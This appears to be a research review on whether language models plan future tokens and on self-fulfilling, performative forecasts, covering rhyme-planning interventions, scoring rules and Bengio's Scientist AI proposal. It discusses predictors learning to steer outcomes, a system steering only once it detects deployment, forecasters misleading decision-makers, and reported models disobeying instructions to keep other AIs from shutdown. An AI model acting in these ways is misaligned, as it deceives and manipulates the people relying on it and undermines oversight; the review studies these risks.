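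The researchers supplied the tokens in between, so "New" was already in the text when the model had to produce "York". They also tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. Accuracy was 95% where the model was over 90% confident of its next token and 26% where it was under 30% confident, so the method worked best on predictable text. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though writing that sequence requires no planning.

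In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) compressed groups of hidden states into a small set of codes, without using probes. They then measured the *mutual information* between groups, which is how much the code for one reveals about the code for another. When a task required looking far ahead, the states before the output shared information with tokens well beyond the next one. When only local grammar mattered, the shared information was mostly about the next token. The models also kept information about correct answers that they didn't give. But mutual information is the same in both directions, and the researchers changed nothing inside the models, so these results don't show whether the information is a plan, a forecast or a by-product.

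### Two explanations for information about the future

Training scores each next-token prediction separately, so it isn't obvious why a model would hold information about later tokens. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) compares two explanations. In *pre-caching*, the model prepares for later predictions by computing information that doesn't help with the next token. In *breadcrumbs*, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and that information also happens to help later.

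They separated the two by changing the training. Normally, an error at one position adjusts the calculation at that position and also the earlier calculations that it drew on. If ℓ_j is the error at position j and θ_i stands for the weights as the model uses them at position i, training follows

the sum, over all i ≤ j, of the gradient of ℓ_j with respect to θ_i.

*Myopic training* keeps only the terms where i = j. A myopic model can still read its earlier hidden states, but training never shaped those states for later use. The difference in performance between the two models therefore measures how much pre-caching helps.

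Wu and colleagues first tried an artificial task in which the input was a series of random numbers. At some positions, the right answer was the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous numbers. Computing each sine when its number arrives is much easier than computing all ten at once. Normally trained networks learned to compute the sines as the numbers arrived, even when only one position in a hundred required the sum. Their error was at most 0.096, while myopic networks had errors from 0.97 to 1.26, which is the error from always answering zero.

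On ordinary text, pre-caching mattered much less. A small GPT-2 model had an error of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use earlier positions at all had an error of 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of earlier text, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. In a second series of models, with up to 2.8 billion weights, the gap between normal and myopic training grew with model size.

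Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) add a third source in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. A model uses the same weights at every position, so a calculation learned because it helps at one position also runs at others, where it may be useless. They also found a much larger gap between normal and myopic training in tiny models trained on children's stories than was found in GPT-2, with errors of 2.53 for normal training and 3.29 for myopic training. Their stricter method may explain part of the difference, because it also stops errors at later positions from adjusting how earlier positions prepare information for later ones to read.

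Rofin and colleagues removed internal features of Gemma 2 2B one at a time and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. Features that mattered mainly for later predictions were less useful for decoding upcoming tokens than features that mattered for the next prediction. For ordinary text, this supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis, which holds that features computed to predict the next token also happen to help with later ones. But these averaged results could miss planning that happens only in unusual tasks, such as writing verse.

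Neither explanation determines whether a signal is a plan. A signal for "accountant" helps the model choose "an" immediately, so myopic training could produce it. It would count as a breadcrumb under Wu and colleagues' test, even though it may meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's requirements. Conversely, a model could pre-cache a number that improves a later prediction but doesn't influence the words in between.

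Even if a model learned a signal for "rabbit" only because it improved predictions, the signal can help cause the model to write "rabbit" when it generates its own text. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the model still writes the word.

### The rabbit at the end of the line

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the rabbit experiment mentioned at the start of this report. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

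The researchers had trained a more readable substitute for parts of the model. It contains 30 million *features*, many of which respond to a recognisable word or idea. They used it to trace "rabbit" back to features that were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The end of "grab it" activated features for its sound, which in turn activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit".

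They then changed those features in the original model. Suppressing "rabbit" produced "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the words before the rhyme changed too. The tracing suggested that when the model wrote "like", the "rabbit" features were promoting features for comparisons, which lead to phrases such as "like a". The signal therefore met both requirements in this couplet.

In another test, the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it". Of the positions they tried, only the line break was one where this changed the probability of the last word. The "green" feature came from a different poem and is active on the word "green" in many contexts, so it represents the word and isn't specific to planning.

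To see how general this was, Lindsey and colleagues added "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. The line ended with the added word in 70% of cases. Some lines suited their new endings well, such as one about boxes of books with pages that "hop and bounce like a rabbit". But the 70% counts only the last word, so it doesn't measure how often the rest of the line adapted.

Suppressing a word the model had chosen on its own is better evidence of how it normally works, but the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, the model may not have planned ahead, or the substitute model may have lacked features for the planned words.

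It is harder to say whether the signal persists in the way a goal does. Nothing the model writes later can change its hidden state at the line break, so even a forecast made there would stay the same despite new evidence. In an animal, a signal that did this would look like a goal. A better test would force an awkward phrase into the middle of the line and see whether the model found another way to end on "rabbit", as a monkey finds another way to grasp a slippery object.

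### Stricter tests in smaller models

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned the rabbit result into a test that can be applied to other models and tasks. A feature has to meet two criteria:

- It must directly promote a particular later token.
- Suppressing it early must change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the later token from the output.

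Given the carrot line, Gemma-2-2B continued, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No set of features met both criteria. The features for "habit" mattered only immediately before that word was written, so the model seems to have improvised, picking a word that fitted the sound and sense of what came before.

On programming problems, the same model sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even within one answer. One problem was to sort pairs of values by the second value, which Python programmers write as `x[1]`. The researchers found a feature that was already promoting "1" several tokens earlier, when the model was about to write a comma. When they suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and "1" never appeared.

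This example meets the criteria, but the last two parts of the second criterion aren't very demanding once the first is met. After the bracket closes, there is nowhere to put "1", so its disappearance adds little evidence. The result would be stronger if the researchers had replaced "1" with "0" and the model had still written the comma and sorted by the first value.

An intervention made too late can also be mistaken for evidence of planning. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, looked for Lindsey and colleagues' result in two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one test, the model had to supply only the last word of a verse, after "And found a hidden passage". Suppressing the natural rhymes and adding "around" at the last position raised the probability of "around" from about 0.00000005 to 0.457, but doing so at any earlier position had almost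 no effect.

Jacopin first presented this sharp peak as a replication, but a correction three months later reported that the same intervention has no effect at the line break in these models. The intervention did work at the position immediately before the word, but that left no words in between for a plan to influence.

### From "an accountant" to a whole line

Hanna and Ameisen tested their two requirements on five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. The two smallest always chose "a" over "an", while the largest chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time. They found features for the coming noun, such as "accountant". Setting these features to zero made a correct "an" less likely, and raising them to five times their usual strength made "an" more likely where the model had got it wrong. The same changes hardly affected "a", which the models tend to choose anyway.

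A simpler explanation is that the "accountant" feature happens to promote "an" directly. The researchers tested this by boosting the feature while holding all other features fixed. The effect became much weaker, so most of it must pass through other features, including some that promote "an". Another objection is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit and so isn't preparing for a later word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models also planned in sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there is 1", where "is 1" is much less likely to be a unit.

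Couplets gave a different result. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. When the researchers suppressed its rhyme features at the end of the first line and added those from another couplet, the model used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so these features helped cause the later word.

A test for backward planning used the second lines written with and without this change, with the last word of each removed. If the changed line had been written to suit the new rhyme, a model steered towards that rhyme should complete it better than the original line. It did about equally well with both. The tracing suggests this is because the model starts the second line with little planning, and features that mark the approaching end of the line then make it look back at the end of the first line for the sound it has to match.

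Some features in the larger models did prepare for a specific word, but only over short phrases. One promoted "night" before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers added such features to ordinary stories, larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase that led to the word.

### Information at the line break that models do not use

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared probes with interventions in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion weights. They call a hidden state *planning-compatible* if a probe can read the coming rhyme from it much better than from states at other positions. They call it a *causally active planning site* if replacing it with the state from another couplet redirects the rhyme.

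In ordinary text, probes could not predict the token eight places ahead any better than a guess based on word frequency. In couplets, the rhyme word came on average eight tokens after the line break, and probes at the line break predicted it far better than probes predicted tokens at that distance in ordinary text. The line-break probe's advantage over a probe at the first word of the new line grew with model size, rising in Gemma-3 from 0.11 for the smallest model to 0.38 for the largest. In the other two families, the advantage was clear only in larger models.

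The researchers then replaced hidden states. For example, when the first line ended in "fright", they put in states from a line ending in "fear" and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". The table shows the results of replacing the state at every layer, averaged over five pairs of lines.

| Model | Replaced at the rhyme word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
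| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Gemma-3-27B was the only exception. In the other 13 models, replacing the state at the line break produced the new rhyme at most 7% of the time, even where a probe could read the rhyme there. These models relied on the rhyme word itself. The line break may hold a copy of the rhyme only because it attends to the word before it. In that case, the signal would correlate with the model's choice of rhyme without causing it, like the wall display that copied the heater's timer.

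In Gemma-3-27B, the influence moved from the rhyme word to the line break at around layer 30 of 62. Ma and Rui traced this to five *attention heads*, the parts of a model that carry information between positions. Replacing only what these five heads carried from the rhyme word to the line break produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% for replacing the whole state at the best single layer. Doing the same with random sets of heads had no effect.

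These percentages are rough because the experiment used only five pairs of lines, and at the best layer the rate varied from 40% to 90% between pairs. In the other models, the original rhyme word was still available when the researchers changed the line break, so the experiment shows only that these models follow the rhyme word when the two conflict. They might still use the line break a little.

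### Where the disagreement comes from

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a much more positive conclusion from similar models. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights, and call implicit planning "a universal mechanism". At the end of the first line, they steered each model from one family of rhymes to another. For example, after a line ending in "brick", one model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When they steered it towards rhymes for "pain", it favoured ending the line with "sun and rain" instead of "every trick".

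In most of the models, steering worked only at the last word of the line. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui found the same for Gemma3 27B and didn't test Gemma2. The two papers disagree about what counts as planning. Maar and colleagues count any early signal that changes the later rhyme and the words before it, whereas Ma and Rui look for a plan that has moved to another position. Steering at "brick" is similar to changing that word in the prompt, and a model that looked back at the word only when it needed a rhyme would respond in the same way.

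Maar and colleagues have separate evidence for backward planning. They took the second lines the models had written, removed the last word, and had the model fill it in without giving it the first line. In every model, the new word fitted the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line must have made a rhyming word more likely.

This seems to contradict Hanna and Ameisen's result, but the two tests differ in sensitivity. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and steered the model towards the new rhyme while it filled the gap. That steering could produce the rhyme whatever the other words were, which would hide a small contribution from them. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the second line could point to the rhyme. Their test is therefore better at detecting slight preparation, but it doesn't show how early that preparation began.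 In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads that carry the rhyme forward mattered mostly towards the end of the line, much as in Hanna and Ameisen's account of Qwen-3.

| Study and task | Does the signal cause the later word? | Does it cause the words leading there? |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues: couplets, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes, in 70% of 25 poems | Yes, in the examples examined |
| Nainani and colleagues: carrot couplet, Gemma-2-2B | Only just before the word | No |
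| Nainani and colleagues: programming, Gemma-2-2B | In some answers | In some answers |
| Hanna and Ameisen: "a" or "an", Qwen-3 14B | Often | Yes, one word ahead |
| Hanna and Ameisen: couplets, Qwen-3 14B | Yes, about 40% of the time | Little sign of it |
| Maar and colleagues: couplets, 23 models | Yes, mostly at the rhyme word | Yes, to some extent |
| Ma and Rui: couplets, 14 models | At the line break, only in Gemma-3-27B | Not measured |

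The clearest cases that meet both requirements are the "rabbit" signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which worked across most of a line, and the "accountant" signal in Qwen-3 14B, which worked across one word. In Gemma-3-27B, a signal at the line break clearly causes the rhyme, and Maar and colleagues' results suggest that it also shapes the words before the rhyme. For most of the other open models, the evidence is consistent with looking back at the rhyme word, with some preparation near the end of the line.

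All of these models are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Several of the studies found more planning in larger models, so their negative results may not apply to current ones.

### Future moves in chess and Sokoban

Networks that play games are a useful comparison because their future moves are easy to identify. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela, a strong chess network, on puzzles that are hard to solve without thinking ahead. A probe of the network's internal state could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Replacing the part of that state for the square where the later move would end had an unusually large effect on Leela's current move. The researchers also found an attention head that carried information from later moves back to earlier ones.

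The signal for the later move therefore helps cause the move that leads to it, which is the equivalent of backward planning. But the experiment measured only the current move, so it doesn't show that the signal causes Leela to play the later one. The signal could be a forecast of what would be best if the game went a certain way, which Leela uses to compare its current options. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) fits this reading, since it found look-ahead as far as the seventh move and evidence that Leela considers several lines of play. It also found that the importance of later moves varied greatly between types of puzzle. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) adds that Leela's learned preferences can override its look-ahead, so a forecast of a good line doesn't always determine the move.

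The evidence for a plan is more direct in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues (2025) examined an agent that learned the game from rewards, with no built-in model of what its moves would do. They found internal plans for pushing particular boxes to particular targets, and altering those plans changed the agent's play accordingly. The signal represents a future course of action and helps produce the moves that carry it out.

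The Sokoban agent's training rewarded moves for what they led to, but training on finished text doesn't reward predictions this way. If a model fails to prepare for "accountant" and predicts "a", the text still continues with "an". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this weakens the pressure to plan, and that models trained by reward on their own output may face more pressure. Consistent with this, Maar and colleagues found more planning in models further trained to follow instructions than in the original models. Nainani and colleagues found that the original Gemma-2-2B already planned on programming problems, but less successfully than the version trained to follow instructions.

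## When a forecast changes what it forecasts

A model trained on finished text can't change the words it is predicting, but people who read a forecast before the event can change what happens. The forecast on the display in the hall of the shared house was also a control signal, because it drew in people who warmed the room, though nobody had chosen it for that effect. Only some ways of training a forecaster favour forecasts whose effects improve its score.

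### Stable forecasts and high-scoring ones

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that forecasts whether borrowers will default. It charges risky applicants a higher interest rate, which makes them more likely to default. Unlike in ordinary machine learning, the choice of model changes the events being predicted, so "the best model" can mean two things. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would have better predicted the events that resulted from its use. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would score better when each is judged on the events that follow from its own use.

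Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. With numbers filled in, suppose that publishing a forecast p makes the chance of heads

0.7 + 0.2(p − 0.5).

Only a forecast of 0.75 matches the chance of heads that results from it, and its average squared error is 0.1875. A forecast of 0.83 has a slightly lower error, 0.1833, even though the chance of heads is then only 0.77. The exaggerated forecast is further from the actual chance, but it also makes the coin more predictable, which lowers the error by more than the mismatch raises it.

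People's reactions to a forecast can also make it less accurate. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a family who learns that a model uses the number of books at home to predict a student's success. If the family buys more books to raise the prediction, the number of books becomes a worse guide to success.

### Three accurate forecasts of a bank run

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts the chance of a run on a bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, so publishing p leads to a true chance f(p). A version of their formula with rounder results is

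f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.05)(p − 0.5)(p − 0.95).

A forecast p is a *fixed point* if f(p) = p, meaning it is still correct after everyone has read it. This formula has three fixed points, at 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95. The table also gives the expected log loss, the usual error measure for language models, averaged over the two possible outcomes.

| Published chance p | True chance f(p) | Expected log loss |
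|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.18 |

Suppose newspapers in three similar towns put the chance of a bank run at 5%, 50% and 95%. All three forecasts are calibrated, meaning that runs happen as often as the forecasts imply. An owner who then keeps only the forecasters with the lowest loss will drop the one who published 50%, even though that forecast was as well calibrated as the others. The owner has unintentionally selected for certainty, and the score doesn't distinguish a town where the bank rarely fails from one where it almost always does.

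The losses in the table are lowest at about 2% and 98%, neither of which is a fixed point, so a forecaster that maximised its score would publish one of those. At 2%, it would understate the risk by half, but it would also calm more readers than an honest 5% would. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about f, the best-scoring forecast between 0 and 1 is almost never a fixed point. They also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, in which the best-scoring probabilities were an average distance of 0.10 from the true ones.

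Changing the scoring rule helps only a little. If an event has two outcomes and the forecast's influence has a known limit, some rules bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to a fixed point. But these rules make accuracy matter vastly more at some probabilities than at others, and still favour one extreme fixed point over the rest. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

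### Reaching a fixed point without choosing it

The newspaper could instead count how often runs followed its last forecast and publish that figure next. If it starts at 40%, the true chance is 37%, so it publishes 37%, then 34%, and eventually settles at 5%. If it starts at 60%, the forecast climbs to 95%. The forecasts influence readers throughout, but the newspaper never compares the two end points. The starting figure alone determines which one the forecast reaches.

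Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* studies training of this kind, which treats the outcomes as given and adjusts only the forecast. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove that *no-regret* algorithms, which over time do about as well as the best single choice in hindsight, converge to a stable equilibrium however people respond to the forecasts. The equilibrium may involve choosing between models at random. Farina and Perdomo think this result helps explain why common methods such as gradient descent tend to prevent runaway feedback.

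A stable outcome isn't necessarily a good one. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) compares a stable point to an echo chamber, because the data collected there never contradict the model. If a newspaper publishes a 95% chance of a run and runs then happen 95% of the time, it has no reason to revise its forecast. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) finds a trade-off between changing the world with forecasts and learning about it from the results. In the paper's worst case, the people in the sample fulfil the forecasts while the wider population does the opposite.

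Sometimes no fixed point exists. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast chance of dying is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without the care and a 20% chance with it. A forecast of 90% triggers the care, which lowers the risk to 20%, but a forecast of 20% withholds the care and the risk returns to 90%, so retraining swings the forecast back and forth. A forecaster that maximised its score would forecast exactly 70%, so the patients would miss the extra care and 90% of them would die. Its expected log loss would be 0.44, compared with at least 1.03 for any forecast that triggered the care.

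### Predict-O-Matic

In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), people argue about what a powerful prediction machine will do. An intern points out that several different answers might each come true if the machine gave them, so it must somehow choose. A mathematician replies that the machine only moves its answers towards what it should have said in the past, which could make its answers cycle and needn't lead to a self-fulfilling one. An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, where a trader can profit by causing an event that nobody else expected. Demski didn't intend any of these characters to be entirely right.

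Much of the later discussion was about whether the machine would have to be aware of itself to give self-fulfilling answers. John Maxwell first argued that a machine that treated itself as another object in the world wouldn't search for such answers by default. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* (2019), he described ways it could reach them anyway. Suppose the machine forecasts by drafting a story about the future and revising whatever it rates as implausible, and its model of the world includes another predictor that is always right. If the story has that predictor announce X, and the announcement would prevent X, the story contradicts the model. The machine then revises the announcement until it reaches one that would come true.

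Repeated use can have the same effect. If operators keep asking the same question, and the machine's input includes its last answer and how people reacted, its answers may change until one stays correct after people react to it. Two machines with no information about themselves could reach such an answer together if each received the other's predictions.

An even simpler learner can drift in this way. Suppose a machine announces A or B each day. When it announces A, A happens 99% of the time, and when it announces B, B always happens. The machine chooses its announcements as if they had no effect, announcing each outcome as often as that outcome has happened so far. Announcing B always produces B, and announcing A occasionally does too, so the machine ends up announcing B nearly every day. A machine can therefore influence events with its forecasts, and even settle on the ones that fulfil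 themselves most reliably, without being self-aware.

### Would a trained predictor learn to steer?

Some people argue that a sufficiently capable predictor would come to choose its outputs for their effects. To predict difficult things, a system must constantly decide which inputs to examine and which calculations to continue, and training shapes these decisions to reduce error. If the system can later reduce error by influencing people or obtaining more computing power, doing so would be a natural extension of what it already does. In the extreme case, the most accurate predictor of a camera's input would seize the camera and feed it a blank image forever.

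The main reply is that when a system trains on a fixed set of past events, its predictions don't affect which event comes next. A worse prediction now, made so that later ones will be easier, is therefore an error with no later benefit, and each training step weakens whatever produced it.

A system that could distinguish training from real use might avoid this penalty by steering only after its release. Its training record would look like that of a system that only predicts. But gradient descent would have to reach such a system through less capable versions, which would sometimes misidentify training as real use, steer during it, and get a worse score. The same record would fit a system that crashed on release or displayed an unrelated image, so the record gives no particular reason to expect steering.

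The reply is convincing about predictors that would have to sacrifice accuracy during training, but less reassuring about situations missing from the past data. If a forecast of 5% and a forecast of 95% would each make itself true, a system can give either without losing accuracy, and a system trained only on events it couldn't affect has no such cases in its training data. The reply also assumes that only gradient descent on each prediction's error selects the system.

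### Incentives that depend on the training method

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests what happens when a second process helps select the system. Its learners could improve their scores either as intended or by changing their own future inputs. The paper calls an incentive *hidden* if it exists but the learner wouldn't learn to follow it, and *revealed* if the learner would learn to.

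In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best guess for both is zero. If its guess for the second number is above 0.5, the first number stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. Such a guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but reduces the error later. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent kept to the intended solution of guessing zero for both.

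Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Large populations often failed the test. The measure of error and the gradient descent within each learner were unchanged, but learners that happened to guess high got easier numbers to predict, so they scored better and population-based training copied them.

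The other test was a game against the learner's own previous move. Cooperating lost the learner half a point in the current round and gained it a point in the next. The researchers had set the learners to maximise only the current reward, so they should have defected every time. Ordinary training produced this behaviour, while population-based training often led to cooperation.

One method, Q-learning, failed even without an outer loop. It estimates the value of each action from past rewards, and in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. A learner that usually repeats its last move tends to cooperate just after cooperating, when the reward is high because of the earlier move, and it can then credit that reward to the current move. So removing selection between models doesn't always hide the incentive.

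The researchers also tried moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefited from its influence. This nearly eliminated the unwanted behaviour in both tests, although cooperation still reached 20% in one arrangement with a small population. It didn't work well in a simulated news service. In that simulation, showing users an article increased their interest in its topic and could attract or drive away different types of user. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but also changed users' interests more. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, which suggests that weaker ones couldn't exploit the incentive.

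These are toy environments, and the researchers built the opportunity for influence into them. The experiments show that two learners with the same error measure can differ in whether they learn to use their influence, but they don't show how often this happens in commercial systems.

Hudson lists four ways in which forecasters might come to steer even if nobody deliberately trains them on the effects of their forecasts:

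- The model searches through possible forecasts and picks the one with the best expected score, because engineers designed it to or because it learned to.
- Something other than gradient descent also selects between models, such as population-based training or economic competition.
- The model learned from historical data but generalises badly to a setting where its forecasts affect the outcome.
- Developers build powerful models by a method that doesn't rely on gradients.

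Krueger and colleagues' experiments are evidence for the risk from selection between models. The argument about capable predictors concerns search and generalisation, which those experiments didn't test.

### Making influence worthless

One remedy is to ask for conditional forecasts, such as what would happen under each of two plans. The forecast then no longer changes the outcome of a given plan, but it can still change which plan people choose.

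Suppose a manager wants a project to succeed, and the true chance of success is 50% under plan 1 and 25% under plan 2. An honest forecaster leads the manager to choose plan 1 and has an expected log loss of 0.69. If the forecaster instead gives plan 1 a 20% chance but is honest about plan 2, the manager chooses plan 2, and the expected loss falls to 0.56 because the outcome of plan 2 is easier to predict. The manager never tries plan 1, so nobody discovers that the forecaster lied about it.

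Hudson's solution is to use two forecasters and score each by how much better it does than the other. If both are honest, each scores zero under either plan, so neither gains from steering the manager towards the more predictable one. Suppose one forecaster gives plan 1 a 20% chance, the other correctly says 50%, and the manager believes the more favourable forecast for each plan. The manager chooses plan 1, and the dishonest forecaster's expected loss is 0.92, compared with 0.69 for the other. Exaggerating a plan's chances doesn't help either, because the manager may choose that plan and expose the error.

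Hudson proves that, among scoring rules that treat all actions and outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can provide this incentive for honesty, so it is unlikely to arise by accident. The main proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson trained a forecaster on how its forecasts affected the decision. It became more accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took but less accurate about the actions overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With competitive scoring, accuracy and results kept improving. Competitive scoring also removed manipulation that a model had already learned, and one version did so faster than training in which the forecasts had no influence.

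### Language models as forecasters

Some recent training has language models forecast events they can't influence. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on more than 2,100 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. The model searched the web for evidence published before each question's cutoff date and was rewarded for low squared error. Its calibration improved by 30–40%, and it slightly outperformed the much more expensive Claude Opus 4.5. Because the events had already happened, the model's forecasts couldn't affect them, and it could earn reward only by predicting them.

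*FutureWorld* (2026) instead trains forecasting agents on a continuing supply of live questions and rewards them once the outcome is known. The outcome is still open when an agent makes its forecast, so if anyone acted on the forecast, training could reward the agent for influencing the outcome. If nobody acts on it, live training is as free of this influence as training on old questions.

Developers may also give a forecaster influence only after training. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people are already using AI forecasters to trade on prediction markets and the stock market. A trade can move the price that other people see, so a system that learned only from settled questions may have effects that its training never scored. Hudson expects generalisation to fail in this situation.

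A model can make extreme forecasts without steering the outcomes. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that models rewarded for matching outcomes can drift towards forecasts near 0% or 100% after enough training. This can happen even with settled questions, where steering is impossible. The drift probably means that the model has stopped searching and reasoning properly.

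A model's written reasoning also can't prove that its forecast is a prediction rather than a control signal. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that a coherent record of reasoning doesn't guarantee that the conclusion came from that reasoning. A forecaster could cite only evidence about the bank and still have chosen its figure for its effect on readers.

### Two forecasters that both say 5%

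Suppose two newspapers publish a 5% chance of a bank run, and both are right. One arrived at 5% by repeatedly correcting its forecast to match what happened. The other tried several forecasters, including one that said 50%, and kept the one with the best record. Both forecasts have the same effect on readers, but only the second newspaper selected its forecaster partly for that effect. A probe that found "5%" inside both systems wouldn't reveal this difference in how the forecasts were selected.

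To classify these forecasts, an investigator first needs to know who sees them and how those people respond. If f(p) is the same for every p, the forecasts don't influence whether there is a run. If they do, the investigator next needs to find out whether the outcomes used in training could have depended on the system's own forecasts. The investigator also has to look beyond the training program, because a company that runs several forecasters on live questions and keeps the most successful one is doing by hand what population-based training does automatically. Consequence-invariant training would have to exclude that choice as well.

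An investigator who can change how readers respond can test whether a forecaster chooses forecasts by score or corrects itself from past outcomes. Suppose the stable fixed points are at 10% and 70%. The expected log loss is 0.33 at 10% and 0.61 at 70%, so a forecaster that chooses by score will publish something near 10%. The investigator then changes the readers' response so that the upper fixed point moves to 97%, where the loss is 0.13, and gives the forecaster time to learn about the change. A forecaster that corrects itself from past outcomes should stay at 10%, because outcomes still match that forecast. One that chooses by score should switch to a forecast near 97%.

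## Safety claims that rest on calling a system a predictor

Some researchers hope to make very capable AI safe by building systems that only forecast. To do serious harm on purpose, a system needs both the ability and an aim that the harm would serve. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who founded the nonprofit LawZero, proposes keeping the ability and leaving out the aim. He compares such a system to the laws of physics, which have no preference for one state of the world over another. A good simulation of a bridge gives the same answer whether or not anyone would gain from its collapse. An AI system that estimated what is true in this way could get better at forecasting diseases, wars or the plans of criminals without coming to prefer any outcome.

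### From oracles to trained assistants

The idea that a system is safe because it only predicts is older than today's language models. Early proposals for *oracle AI* would have confined a finished superintelligence and let it only answer questions. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio says people who considered such proposals assumed engineers would have to train the oracle by rewarding good predictions. Such training could reward an oracle for false answers that made its later predictions easier.

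Another version of the claim treats a language model that has only learned to continue text as a *simulator*, which can continue a villain's speech or a doctor's letter without sharing the villain's or the doctor's aims. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considered how people might use such a model safely by choosing the text it continues. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) looked for safety guarantees about goal-seeking processes inside the simulation.

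Companies now train their models further with reinforcement learning. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the reward comes from people's preferences, training selects answers for their effect on those people. A model trained this way is an agent in the sense used here, even though it still generates text by assigning probabilities to the next token.

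Bengio also blames the first stage of training, in which models learn to imitate human text. In experiments, models have disobeyed instructions in order to keep other AI systems from being shut down. It isn't clear how this would earn them any reward, but people protect others like themselves, so Bengio suspects that the models learned the behavior from that text.

### How Scientist AI would work

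Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed *Scientist AI* as an alternative to such agents. It would form theories that explain its data and use them to answer questions with probabilities. People could use it for research, or to check actions that other AI agents propose. Bengio and colleagues then worked out formal requirements for its core, the *Predictor*, which takes a statement y and a context x and gives a probability, Q(y | x). They specify what training must achieve, but they don't provide a complete algorithm or report experiments.

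Before training, software would mark each item in the data as a fact or as a claim someone made. Measurements, proofs and the outputs of programs count as facts, and almost everything else is recorded as something a certain source said at a certain time. When the Flat Earth Society writes that the Earth is accelerating upwards, the Predictor learns only that the society wrote this. It still has to estimate whether the claim is true, because its truth is one possible explanation of why the society made it.

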